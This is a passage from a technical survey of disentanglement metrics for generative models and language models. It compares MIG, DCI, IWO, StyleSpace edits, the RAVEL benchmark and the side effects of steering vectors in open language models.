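Watcharasupat and Lerch (2021), in *Evaluation of Latent Space Disentanglement in the Presence of Interdependent Attributes*, change what MIG divides by. Suppose the runner-up coordinate for factor yᵢ is the one assigned to factor yⱼ. In a perfect code, each coordinate determines its own factor and the other way round, so the gap is

I(zᵢ; yᵢ) − I(zⱼ; yᵢ) = H(yᵢ) − [H(yᵢ) − H(yᵢ | yⱼ)] = H(yᵢ | yⱼ).

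This is the largest gap a perfect code can have, so the dependency-aware MIG (DMIG) divides by it instead of H(yᵢ). In the example with yes/no factors, DMIG is 0.72/0.72 = 1. If the runner-up has no assigned factor, DMIG divides by H(yᵢ), as MIG does.

Watcharasupat and Lerch tested DMIG on recordings of single musical notes. They trained an autoencoder to store brightness and depth, two strongly correlated qualities of a sound, in two particular coordinates. MIG stayed at around 0.01 even when these coordinates followed the two qualities well. Over the same period, DMIG rose to 1 and then exceeded it, which is possible because the conditional entropy of a continuous variable can be negative. Watcharasupat and Lerch acknowledge that the lack of an upper limit at 1 is a problem. DMIG also still gives the rotated code a score of 0, because the gap itself is still zero.

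Almudévar and Ortega, whose definition of disentanglement conditions on a variable's own factor, measure two quantities. Minimality is the share of a coordinate's information that concerns one factor, and sufficiency is the share of the information about a factor that one coordinate holds:

m_ij = I(zⱼ; yᵢ) / I(zⱼ; x) and s_ij = I(zⱼ; yᵢ) / I(yᵢ; x),

where x is the image. To estimate them, Almudévar and Ortega sort the coordinates and any continuous factors into bins. The image determines both the code and the factors, so the denominators are simply the entropies H(zⱼ) and H(yᵢ). The overall minimality takes the best factor for each coordinate and averages over the coordinates, while the overall sufficiency takes the best coordinate for each factor and averages over the factors.

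The perfect code for the dependent factors scores 1 on both minimality and sufficiency. If we instead rotate two independent yes/no factors by 45 degrees, each coordinate takes three values, has an entropy of 1.5 bits, and shares 0.5 bits of information with each factor. Minimality is then 1/3 and sufficiency is 1/2.

Their main test varies two things separately. They draw four independent numbers ε₁ to ε₄ and mix them to make the factors:

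yᵢ = δεᵢ + ((1 − δ)/3) · (sum of the other three), sorted into five classes.

They then mix the factors to make the code:

zⱼ = cos(πz′ⱼ/5), with z′ⱼ = αyⱼ + ((1 − α)/3) · (sum of the other three factors).

The factors are independent at δ = 1 and identical at δ = 1/4. Each coordinate stores one factor at α = 1 and all four equally at α = 1/4. Almudévar and Ortega wanted a score to be 1 whenever α = 1, and to rise as the factors become more dependent if α stays the same. Only minimality and sufficiency met both requirements. MIG, SAP and the DCI scores were below 1 even with independent factors and a perfect code. FactorVAE, MIG, SAP and an older modularity score never reached their maximum when dependence was greatest, and DCI disentanglement and completeness hardly changed with dependence.

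The second requirement is debatable. At δ = 1/4 the four factors are equal, so any average of them equals each one, and a code that mixes them completely gets a perfect score. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) requires the opposite, that the score of a fixed encoder should not change with the correlation between the factors. It counts it as an error when an entangled code scores higher because the data are correlated. This requirement is better for someone who wants independent controls, because a height control that also lengthens the feet is just as entangled in a population where height and foot length usually go together.

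No score that Joshi and colleagues examined closely passed all their tests. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC), a common score, pairs each factor with a different coordinate and averages the correlations. It rose as high as 0.97 for an entangled code when the factors were strongly correlated. DCI disentanglement fell close to zero for any substantial mixing, so a rotated code that preserved all the information scored much the same as a useless one. It also dipped for perfect codes when one factor was a function of another, because the predictor divided its weight between the two matching coordinates.

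### Factors that share a coordinate or spread over several

Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, point out that MIG and similar scores choose the best coordinate for each factor separately, so one coordinate can represent several factors. Scores can also fall when a code improves. In their example, one coordinate predicts both the colour and the shape of an object with 75 per cent accuracy, and another contains only noise. If the second coordinate learns to predict shape with 70 per cent accuracy, the code moves closer to having one coordinate per factor, but MIG, SAP and DCI all fall. Mahon and colleagues therefore match each factor to a different coordinate, choosing the matching with the highest total mutual information.

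The other problem is information that no single coordinate contains. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent random bits, and a factor is 1 exactly when they differ. Neither bit alone helps predict the factor, but together they determine it. A score computed from one coordinate at a time will miss this information.

Mahon and colleagues propose two scores. Single-neuron classification predicts a factor from its matched coordinate alone and adjusts the accuracy a for the accuracy r expected by chance, giving (a − r)/(1 − r), or 0 if this is negative. Neuron knockout trains one network to predict the factor from the whole code and another to predict it from the code without the matched coordinate. The score is the difference in their accuracy, which should be large if only the matched coordinate stores the factor.

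A β-VAE was trained on synthetic pictures of an object in a room, and a network given its whole code predicted the factors with an average accuracy of 99.8 per cent. Removing the coordinate matched to the factor being predicted lowered this average by only 8 percentage points, so the other coordinates also contained most of the information about that factor.

The researchers also withheld certain combinations of shape and size from training and tested whether a classifier could recognise them from the code. Across three datasets, accuracy on these combinations correlated at 0.85 with single-neuron classification, 0.72 with neuron knockout, 0.57 with MIG, 0.46 with DCI disentanglement and 0.11 with the IRS. The classifier was barely above chance on two of the datasets, so these figures partly reflect differences between datasets. On the room pictures alone, the correlation with MIG was 0.80,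 nearly as high as the 0.85 for single-neuron classification.

Neuron knockout does not correct for dependence between factors. For a perfect code of two independent, balanced yes/no factors, removing a coordinate lowers accuracy on its factor from 100 to 50 per cent, giving a score of 0.5. If the factors agree 80 per cent of the time, the other coordinate still predicts the missing factor with 80 per cent accuracy, so the score falls to 0.2. The single-neuron classification score is 1 in both cases.

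### Finding the directions before scoring

The rotated code suggests looking for the factors' directions first. Saha, Joshi and Whitaker (2025), in *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions*, do this in three steps:

1. Fix one factor, encode many images in which the others vary, and find the direction along which the codes vary least.
2. Repeat this for other values of the factor to get directions u₁ to u_N, and choose the unit vector u that maximises Σ (u·uᵢ)².
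3. Calculate MIG from the projections of the codes onto these vectors instead of from the coordinates. A version of the FactorVAE score compares the directions by their cosine.

If a factor is linear in the code, y = r·z, holding it constant removes all variation along r. The method then finds r, the read-out direction, and gives the rotated code the maximum score. The method requires every latent to carry information, because an unused latent would vary least no matter which factor was held constant.

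The improvement was greatest for AVAE, a model whose training does not encourage factors to align with the axes. On the room pictures, its MIG rose from 0.08 to 0.67 and its FactorVAE score from 73 to 92. For β-TCVAE, whose training does encourage alignment, MIG rose only from 0.40 to 0.46, and on simple two-dimensional shapes MIG fell from 0.20 to 0.18.

Saha and colleagues take right angles between these directions as a sign of disentanglement, and AVAE's directions were all almost perpendicular. As in the InterFaceGAN argument, near-right angles are expected if the factors are independent and linear in an isotropic code. If the factors are dependent, both the angles and MIG would also reflect their correlation.

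Geyer, Torcinovich and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models*, measure the angles themselves and allow each factor to depend nonlinearly on several directions. For each factor, they train a stack of linear layers that shrinks the code by one dimension at a time. At every size, a separate nonlinear network predicts the factor from the remaining dimensions, so each layer learns to drop the direction b that matters least. That direction's weight α is the resulting rise in prediction error divided by the total improvement over guessing the mean.

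The importance-weighted orthogonality (IWO) of factors j and k compares their two sets of directions:

IWO = 1 − Σ_l Σ_m √(α_l α_m) (b_l·b_m)².

For factors with one direction each, it is 1 minus the squared cosine of the angle between them. The importance-weighted rank (IWR) measures how few directions a factor needs:

IWR = 1 + Σ_l α_l log_d α_l.

It is 1 if one direction carries all the weight and 0 if all d directions carry the same weight.

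In one artificial test, each of five factors depended on its own pair of coordinates. A random rotation of the code lowered DCI disentanglement from 0.99 to 0.21 but left IWO at 0.98 and IWR at 0.69. Geyer and colleagues then trained 2,160 variational autoencoders, using six methods on six datasets, and compared the metrics' scores with how well three kinds of model predicted the factors from the codes. The table gives the correlations, averaged over the six training methods.

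| Model that predicts the factors | DCI disentanglement | MIG | IWO | IWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Neural network | 0.08 | −0.06 | 0.43 | 0.28 |

The pattern fits how these models work. A random forest splits the data on one coordinate at a time, so it benefits when factors line up with the axes. Logistic regression and neural networks first take weighted sums of the coordinates, which can undo a rotation. There were some exceptions to the average results. For neural networks on coloured two-dimensional shapes, the correlation was −0.25 for IWO and −0.77 for IWR.

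### Reading a factor and changing it

Geyer and colleagues conclude that the quality of a representation is more closely related to the orthogonality of its factors than to their disentanglement. By quality they mean how well other models can predict the factors from the code. Someone editing an image instead needs the generator to change one factor without changing the others.

If one factor depends only on one subspace of the code, and a second factor only on a perpendicular subspace, then moving the code within the first subspace should not change the second factor. This assumes that the image generated from the edited code has the factors that the prediction networks would predict from that code. The assumption may fail because the networks were trained on the codes of ordinary images, and an edit can produce a code unlike any of them.

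Geyer and colleagues give one example of moving the code, in a β-VAE trained on the room pictures. Moving along each factor's most important direction mainly changed that factor, whereas moving the coordinate that DCI had matched to floor colour also changed the viewing angle. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one model out of 2,160.

A low IWO does not rule out controls without cross-effects either. In the linear model with both correlated factors and entangled controls, the read-outs are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), so IWO is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, but the dual basis still gives such controls. IWO also depends on the units of the code. In the earlier rescaling example, halving the code's second coordinate raises IWO from 0.22 to 0.64, although the outputs stay the same.

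The IRS can favour the wrong control, as the conditional test did in the model with both correlated factors and entangled controls. If that model's attribute scores range from −1 to 1, the IRS is 1 for z₁, which changes both attributes, and 0.63 for z₂, which changes only s₂.

DCI ranks z₁ and z₂ correctly here. Regressing the attributes on the code gives s₁ = z₁ and s₂ = 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂, so z₁ has importances of 1 and 0.6 and a disentanglement score of 0.05, while z₂ has importances of 0 and 0.8 and a score of 1. In a linear model, this regression recovers the cross-effect matrix K, and Dⱼ measures how far control j's effects are concentrated on one attribute. The IRS instead depends on the matrix by which the encoder combines the factors, which is the inverse of K. DCI loses this advantage when the generator is not the encoder's inverse or when the predictor's importances differ from the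 regression weights.

In Almudévar and Ortega's experiments with trained encoders, minimality correlated strongly with the IRS on all three datasets, at every level of dependence between factors, while most older scores correlated with it weakly or even negatively. Almudévar and Ortega argue that a coordinate with a high IRS can control its factor without changing the others. z₁ is a counterexample, so the correlation is good evidence about how factors affect codes but weaker evidence about how codes affect images.

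Sufficiency correlated most strongly with how accurately a random forest trained on 1,000 examples could predict a factor from a single coordinate, and this correlation stayed stable as the factors became more dependent. Sufficiency is therefore useful for choosing a code to predict factors from, but it gives little information about which coordinate to move to change a given factor.

### Entanglement that averages hide

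When Träuble and colleagues trained models on data in which two factors were correlated, the models entangled those factors. However, the β-VAE, FactorVAE, MIG, SAP and DCI scores showed no clear trend as the correlation grew, whether they were calculated on correlated or uncorrelated images. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only the two correlated factors, DCI tracked the entanglement, while the others showed a weak trend or none.

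Averaging explains part of this. Suppose a code has six factors and six equally important coordinates. Four coordinates store one factor each, and the other two each mix the remaining two factors equally. Each mixed coordinate scores 1 − log₆ 2 = 0.61, so DCI disentanglement, the average over all six coordinates, is still 0.87, although it would be 0 if calculated on the entangled pair alone.

Träuble and colleagues note a more basic limitation of the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores. Both scores would be perfect for a code that consisted of the true factors, even if those factors were correlated, and the β-VAE score can also be perfect for a linear mixture of the factors.

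Träuble and colleagues found the entangled pairs by treating the DCI importances as links between factors and coordinates. They raised a threshold, deleting the links that fell below it, and scored each pair of factors by the highest threshold at which both still belonged to the same connected group. This is the score that rose from 0.08 to 0.38 for object size and viewing angle. With links based on mutual information, it rose only from 0.17 to 0.28, so the choice of measure affects how visible the entanglement is.

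More recent work still relies on averages. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) trained its model on room pictures with one, two or three correlated pairs of factors. DCI fell from 0.84 without correlations to about 0.80 with them, and the FactorVAE score stayed between 0.93 and 1.00. The paper concludes that its method separates correlated factors. That may be right, but DCI varied by about 0.1 between training runs even without correlations, so the averages could easily miss an entangled pair. Scores for the correlated pairs alone would be a better test.

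Large codes can also score well by chance, because some coordinate will happen to match any factor. Joshi and colleagues computed MCC for a code of random noise with half as many coordinates as samples, and the score was 0.83. The ratio of coordinates to samples is much higher for a language model layer with 4,096 activations measured on a few hundred labelled texts. DCI disentanglement was less prone to this problem, but for an entangled code it rose from 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of coordinates grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors. Joshi and colleagues recommend using far more samples than coordinates and always reporting a random code's score for comparison.

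## Metrics that move a control and measure the output

None of the scores in the previous section involves moving a control. The "correlated only" and "both" models showed that samples of attribute scores alone cannot reveal cross-effects, so a test of controls has to include edits.

### Estimating cross-effects

For a trained generator, one can estimate the cross-effect matrix K by editing many outputs:

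1. Draw random codes, generate their outputs and score every attribute.
2. Move each code by the same step along one control and score every attribute again.
3. Average the change in each score. This gives one column of the matrix.
4. Divide the column by the average change in the control's own attribute.
5. Repeat for the other controls.

The table works through this for two controls and four faces. All the numbers are invented.

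| Face | Age control: change in age | Age control: change in eyeglasses | Eyeglasses control: change in age | Eyeglasses control: change in eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |

The averages form a matrix with rows (0.5, 0) and (0.2, 0.4). Dividing each column by its intended effect gives rows (1, 0) and (0.4, 1). Moving the age control far enough to raise the age score by 1 therefore also raises the eyeglasses score by 0.4.

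The zero is misleading because the eyeglasses control changed the apparent age of every face, making two look older and two look younger. The average absolute change in age is 0.15, or 0.375 per unit of intended change.

Shen and colleagues carried out the first three steps when they re-scored 2,000 edited faces. The fourth step makes one of their results look worse. In Progressive GAN, the eyeglasses control raised the eyeglasses score by 0.24 and the gender score (towards male) by 0.37, so the side effect was 1.5 times the intended effect. The age control's largest side effect, also on gender, was 0.7 times the intended effect. Part of this gap may come from the units, since the same change may be large for one score and small for another. Dividing each score by its standard deviation across generated images would make the scores easier to compare.

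They also repeated the test in StyleGAN's W space while changing the code in only some of the generator's 18 layers. The eyeglasses control worked almost entirely through the first four layers, but the age control raised the age score by 0.23 when applied only to layers five and six, and by 0.19 when applied only to layers seven and eight. An age edit confined to layers five through eight should therefore add fewer eyeglasses.

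A cross-effect matrix covers only the attributes someone chose to score. Shen and colleagues also used a face-recognition network to measure how much each edit changed the person's identity, on a scale from 0 to 1. The age control scored 0.53 in Progressive GAN and 0.28 in W, a difference that none of the five attribute scores measures directly.

### Perceptual path length and linear separability

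Karras and colleagues wanted measures for StyleGAN that needed neither an encoder nor known factors. Perceptual path length measures how quickly the image changes along a path between two random codes. For codes in W it is

E[d(g(w_t), g(w_{t+ε})) / ε²], with w_t = (1 − t)w₁ + tw₂.

Here w₁ and w₂ are random codes, t is a random number between 0 and 1, and ε is 0.0001. The distance d is LPIPS, the perceptual image distance that Wang and Ponce also used. The formula for Z is the same except that the path follows an arc instead of a straight line. Because d behaves like a squared distance, the result is an average squared speed rather than a path length. Karras and colleagues cropped the images to the face and averaged over 100,000 samples.

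Linear separability measures how well a flat boundary in the latent space can separate images with and without an attribute. They generated 200,000 images, labelled them with a classifier for each of 40 attributes, and kept the half with the most confident labels. They then fitted a linear support vector machine to the codes. The score is

exp(Σᵢ H(Yᵢ | Xᵢ)),

where Xᵢ is the side of the boundary on which a code lies, Yᵢ is the classifier's label, and H is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the side is known. A perfect score is 1, and lower is better on both measures.

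The table gives results for faces. The StyleGAN figures come from the published code, where Karras, Laine and Aila measured both latent spaces of one trained network. The endpoint column uses only the starts and ends of paths, so it avoids the regions of W that the generator was never trained on.

| Generator and latent space | Path length | Path length, endpoints | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
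| Traditional generator, Z | 412.0 | 415.3 | 10.78 |
| Traditional generator with a mapping network, Z | 896.2 | 902.0 | 170.29 |
| Traditional generator with a mapping network, W | 324.5 | 212.2 | 6.52 |
| StyleGAN, Z | 664.9 | 666.1 | 165.0 |
| StyleGAN, W | 233.3 | 197.2 | 3.74 |

The separability scores exaggerate the gap because they multiply over 40 attributes. A score of 165 means an average uncertainty of 0.18 bits per attribute, and 3.74 means 0.05 bits. If every attribute were evenly split, these uncertainties would correspond to error rates of about 3 and 0.5 per cent. A rare attribute adds little to the score even if the boundary separates it badly, because its label is already easy to guess.

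W does better on both measures, but neither tests for side effects. The next table shows both measures for the four linear models from earlier, computed using straight paths and the squared distance between pairs of attribute scores.

| Model | Path length | Separability | Change in s₂ when control 1 raises s₁ by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Correlated only | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Entangled only | 4 | 1 | 1 |
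| Both | 4 | 1 | 0.6 |

All four models have the same path length because path length in a linear model depends only on the variances of the scores. Separability is perfect because every score is linear in the code. Two attributes can each have a flat boundary that separates them perfectly, even if moving across one boundary changes both attributes.

Path length detects curvature but not invertible linear mixing. For the quadratic generator, with s₁ = z₁ and s₂ = z₂ + z₁²/2, path length is 6 in the original latent space and 5 in a straightened space whose coordinates equal the scores. Any invertible linear mixing of the straightened coordinates also gives 5, because straight paths remain straight and pass through the same images. *OOGAN* (2019) similarly objects that path length reflects how smoothly images change and cannot show whether a change mixes several factors, and that a latent dimension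 with no effect would get the best score.

### Single channels in StyleSpace

StyleGAN2 converts each code in W into 9,088 numbers, called style channels, which adjust individual parts of the generator's layers. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) treat these channels as a separate latent space, S. They first compared Z, W and S with the DCI scores, using classifiers to label generated faces.

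| Space | Coordinates | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 512 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 512 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| S | 9,088 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

This comparison involves no edits, and it may unfairly favor S. Codes with many coordinates can score well by chance, and Wu and colleagues trained each predictor on about 10,000 faces, barely more than the number of channels. The result also depends on the sample. In a second comparison, with less natural images, S scored only 0.63 for disentanglement, against 0.54 for a space that gives each layer its own W code.

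The edits by Wu and colleagues are better evidence. For each of 26 attributes, they ranked the channels by how consistently each channel's values in example faces differed from the average, then inspected edits along the top 30. They found at least one clean single-channel control for 16 attributes, including eyeglasses, grey hair and smiling. The other ten tended to be correlated with other visible features. For example, no single channel controlled "young", although wrinkles, eyeglasses and grey hair each had their own channels. Someone building an age control from these channels could leave out the ones for eyeglasses.

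To compare methods, Wu and colleagues introduced Attribute Dependency. They edit a face until the classifier's output for the target attribute t has changed by a chosen amount, then measure the change Δlᵢ in the output for every other attribute i. With k other attributes, and σᵢ as the standard deviation of output i across generated images, the score is

mean-AD = E[(1/k) Σ_{i≠t} Δlᵢ/σᵢ].

A second version, max-AD, takes the largest term instead of the average. For edits to gender, grey hair and lipstick, single channels had lower scores than InterFaceGAN and another method, GANSpace, at every edit strength tested. But the published formula has no absolute values, so a rise in one attribute can cancel a fall in another in the average, and max-AD can miss a large fall. If the calculations followed the formula, some edits with low scores could still have changed other attributes.

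### RAVEL: changing one fact about a city

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu et al., 2024) tests whether an intervention on a language model can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. The dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each city has six attributes: country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

Suppose a researcher has found a feature, such as a set of directions in the model's activations, meant to encode a city's continent. The researcher gives the model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the feature's value with its value from a prompt about Tokyo. The output should change from "Europe" to "Asia". The same replacement in the prompt "People in Paris speak" should leave the output as "French". Using a value from a real input avoids pushing the activations to an arbitrary setting.

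RAVEL has two basic scores:

- Cause is the share of prompts about the target attribute for which the answer changes to the second entity's value.
- Iso is the share of prompts about another attribute for which the answer stays correct, averaged over the other attributes.

The Disentangle score is the average of the two. The table shows this score, as a percentage, for Llama 2 7B on entities and prompt templates not used to find the features.

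| Method of choosing what to replace | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Subspace used by a linear classifier | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Individual neurons, trained for Cause | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Individual neurons, trained for Cause and Iso | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Subspace, trained for Cause | 56.5 | 57.3 |
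| Subspace, trained for Cause and Iso | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. The other methods all use perpendicular directions, but their scores range from 39 to 66 per cent. Principal components did no better than replacing the whole vector. The best results came from training on the effects of interventions, including unwanted effects.

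Because the Disentangle score averages Iso and Cause, an intervention that does nothing can still score 50 per cent. If the model answers every prompt correctly, such an intervention has an Iso of 1 and a Cause of 0. Huang and colleagues found that replacing more dimensions generally raised Cause and lowered Iso.

All five methods trained with labels or interventions had difficulty separating country from language and latitude from longitude, but language and continent could be separated. Some failures may be reasonable consequences of the edit, like grey hair after ageing. In RAVEL, a method must change Paris's country to Japan while keeping its continent as Europe, even though a city's country determines its continent.

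A later benchmark, *MIB* (2025), includes a RAVEL task. It reports that in Gemma-2 2B, replacing the full vector fails to isolate a city's country, but replacing only a trained subspace isolates it with high accuracy in the middle layers. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods improved results substantially in a competition based on MIB, which suggests that earlier results were limited partly by the use of fixed linear directions.

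*SAEBench* (2025) adapts RAVEL to sparse autoencoders by training a mask that selects which autoencoder entries to copy from Tokyo to Paris. One autoencoder in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) scored 0.70 for Cause and 0.74 for isolation on Gemma-2 2B, so side effects remained common. *C²R* (2026) reduced two known faults of sparse autoencoders, splitting one concept between several entries and absorbing one concept into another's entry, but its RAVEL score was about the same as the baseline's.

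Small differences in these scores can be noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) evaluated one autoencoder five times with different random seeds. The combined RAVEL score had a mean of 0.706 and a standard deviation of 0.001, while Cause had a mean of 0.676 and a standard deviation of 0.019. Because the combined score is the average of Cause and isolation, it can be this steady only if isolation falls by nearly as much as Cause rises. Runs with the same combined score may therefore have different side effects. Chanin estimates that a difference in Cause between two single runs is reliable only if it is at least 0.075.

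Metrics that intervene can also be poor. Another SAEBench test removes entries from the autoencoder and compares the damage to the intended classifier with the damage to unrelated ones. Chanin found that scores on the version that removes 500 entries fell as the autoencoders received more training.

### Choices that change the result

Measuring only a small edit can miss a side effect that grows nonlinearly, as in the quadratic generator at z₁ = 0. Plotting the side effect per unit of intended change against the size of the edit can reveal it, because the line is flat for a linear generator and sloped for a nonlinear one.

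Methods should also be compared at the same intended change, since a weak edit has small side effects. Wu and colleagues adjust the step for each image until the target's score has changed by the chosen amount, to within 5 per cent of a standard deviation. They measure the change in the logit, the classifier's raw output, because probabilities flatten near 0 and 1. Raising the logit from −1 to 1 raises the probability by 0.46, but raising it from 3 to 5 adds only 0.04. They also warn that very strong edits produce unrealistic images, on which classifiers behave unpredictably. RAVEL has a different limitation, because it does not count changes in the model's probabilities that leave its answer the same.

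The starting point matters because cross-effects vary between codes, and a face that already has eyeglasses cannot gain them. Grouping the results by starting attributes would show these differences. Wu and colleagues edited faces with little or none of the target attribute, dropped those that could not reach the chosen change, and compared all methods on the same 3,000 images. Using the same images makes the comparison fair, but the dropped faces may be the hardest ones, so their number is worth reporting. The consistency test of Shu and colleagues is useful for measuring interactions between controls because it redraws several coordinates together.

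Reporting the average absolute change next to the signed one reveals cancellation, as in the invented example. But absolute changes are never negative, so classifier noise alone produces an apparent side effect. Wu and colleagues measure this noise by keeping the code fixed and changing only the random inputs that affect fine details such as hair texture. Averaging over attributes can also hide a problem. If changing a city's country always changed its language but none of its other four attributes, Iso would still be 0.8, although the full matrix would show the failure.

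The classifier used to score images may confuse correlated attributes. Wu and colleagues found that a lipstick classifier could miss obvious lipstick on a man, and a grey-hair classifier could miss grey hair on a woman. They therefore measure how much an edit changes the classifier's score instead of using the score itself. This removes a constant error, such as a lower lipstick score for all men, but an edit that makes a face more masculine can still change the lipstick score without changing the lipstick.

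To detect this, one can test the scorer on labelled images that include every combination of the attributes. Among people without eyeglasses, for example, the eyeglasses score should not depend on age. If it rose by 0.3 for each unit of age, then 0.3 of the 0.4 spillover measured in the invented example would come from the scorer, and the age control's real effect on eyeglasses would be only 0.1.

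## Language models: side effects of perpendicular steering vectors

Most steering vectors are used to control broader behaviours than the single facts in RAVEL. When the target is warmth or caution, for example, a side effect can appear almost anywhere in an answer.

When someone adds a vector v to a language model's activations at one layer, the later layers correspond to the generator. Each later layer computes an output from the activations and adds it to them, so v carries forward unchanged but also alters what those layers add. For a small v, the total change a few layers later is about Jv, where J is the identity matrix plus a term for the altered outputs. Because of that term, two perpendicular vectors can produce changes that are not perpendicular.

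The change also spreads to later tokens, because they draw on the activations of earlier ones. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered a model towards acting on its own. Steering had a significant effect when applied only while the model read the prompt, but not when applied only while it wrote its answer.

### Sixty-seven behaviours

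Ong and colleagues measured cross-effects in three open models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their 67 behaviours range from empathy and use of analogies to fixing bugs and refusing risky requests. For each model they took these steps:

1. Compute a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it.
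2. Find the widest range of steering strengths at which the text stays coherent.
3. Generate four answers at each of five strengths in that range, for 96 prompts. The prompts come from six sets, including ambiguous requests, coding questions, angry customers and borderline-harmful requests.
4. Grade every answer on all 67 behaviours with a separate language model.
5. For each prompt, fit a straight line to the scores as the strength increases. Average the slopes over the prompts and multiply by the width of the range.

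This took about 128,000 answers per model. Some vectors failed to change their own behaviour reliably, which left 52, 52 and 47 usable controls.

In Gemma-3-4B, 33 per cent of the pairs of a control and another behaviour showed a statistically significant effect, compared with 49 and 50 per cent in the other two models. A typical control therefore changed 22 to 33 behaviours besides its own. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, and the largest in Gemma-3-4B exceeded one point. Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, so the side effects do not come from disturbing the model in general.

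About 64 per cent of the variance in the matrix lay along a single axis, from long answers full of examples and suggestions to short, minimal ones. Within these ranges, most side effects grow roughly in proportion to steering strength, so a user cannot avoid them just by taking small steps. A straight line fitted poorly for 12 to 23 per cent of prompts, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance, but adding a quadratic term improved the fit only slightly.

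### Opposite signs

The matrix is often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26 per cent had effects with opposite signs. Nearly all of these sign differences were reproduced in repeated tests on separate halves of the prompts.

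Two steering vectors can have different side effects on each other's target behavior, and no symmetric measure of similarity can predict both effects. Cosine similarity, for example, is the same for (v₁, v₂) as for (v₂, v₁), so it gives a single prediction for both. Perpendicular vectors can have such unequal side effects even in a linear model. Suppose the read-outs are (1, 0) for thoroughness and (0, 1) for disclosing uncertainty, and the steering vectors are v₁ = (1, 0.5) and v₂ = (−0.5, 1). The read-outs are orthogonal, and so are the steering vectors, but v₁ raises disclosure by 0.5 and v₂ lowers thoroughness by 0.5.

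These pairs also conflict with the simplest explanation of side effects, that a difference of means inherits the correlations in its data. If that were so, in the linear model each control's effect on the other score would be proportional to the covariance of the two scores, so both effects would have the same sign. Passing the vectors through linear later layers would not change this. The explanation can fail because the later layers are nonlinear, or because the vectors and the scores come from different data. The second cause is plausible here, since Ong and colleagues compute the vectors at the last token of specially written prompts and then grade answers to other prompts.

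Cosine similarity performs worse than asymmetry alone can explain. A symmetric measure gets one sign right in every opposite-signed pair, so it could still predict 87 to 91 per cent of the signs among mutually significant pairs. But when Ong and colleagues predicted each behaviour's effects from a line fitted to the other behaviours, cosine similarity explained only 6, 1 and 19 per cent of the variance in the three models. The best of several variants, which they chose after seeing the results, explained 22, 23 and 19 per cent.

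A common safety check performs even worse. It treats a steering vector as safe if its cosine with the model's refusal direction is low. In all three models, the correlation between that cosine and the measured effect on refusal was slightly negative and not significantly different from zero.

### Forecasting side effects from ordinary text

Ong and colleagues propose a forecast that treats the control and the affected behaviour differently. They collect 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model, record the activations at two layers, and fit two things:

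- a matrix W that predicts the later activations (layer 20 in Gemma-3-4B) from those at the steering layer (layer 16);
- a read-out rⱼ for each behaviour, which predicts its score from the later activations.

The predicted effect of control i on behaviour j is ⟨Wvᵢ, rⱼ⟩, the inner product of the propagated control Wvᵢ and the read-out rⱼ. This can differ from ⟨Wvⱼ, rᵢ⟩, even in sign, so control i may be predicted to increase behaviour j while control j decreases behaviour i. The formula also applies to behaviours that nobody has managed to steer, because the affected behaviour needs only a read-out.

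The table shows how well each method ranked the side effects of a held-out control, scored by rank correlation with the measured effects. The test includes only behaviours that the read-outs detected reliably in ordinary text.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the two steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Cosine after whitening | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
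| Read-out without propagation | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Propagation forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Read-out of the actual change after steering | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Ceiling set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Propagation predicts side effects better than the cosine does, but its accuracy remains far below the ceiling. Replacing Wvᵢ with the actual change in activations helps little, so most of the error comes from the read-outs. When Ong and colleagues refitted the read-outs to the measured effects of other controls, the correlation for unseen controls in Gemma-3-4B rose from 0.33 to 0.65. Linear read-outs can therefore predict the effects of interventions much better, but fitting to ordinary text does not find the ones that do. A dual basis built from read-outs fitted to ordinary text would have the same errors.

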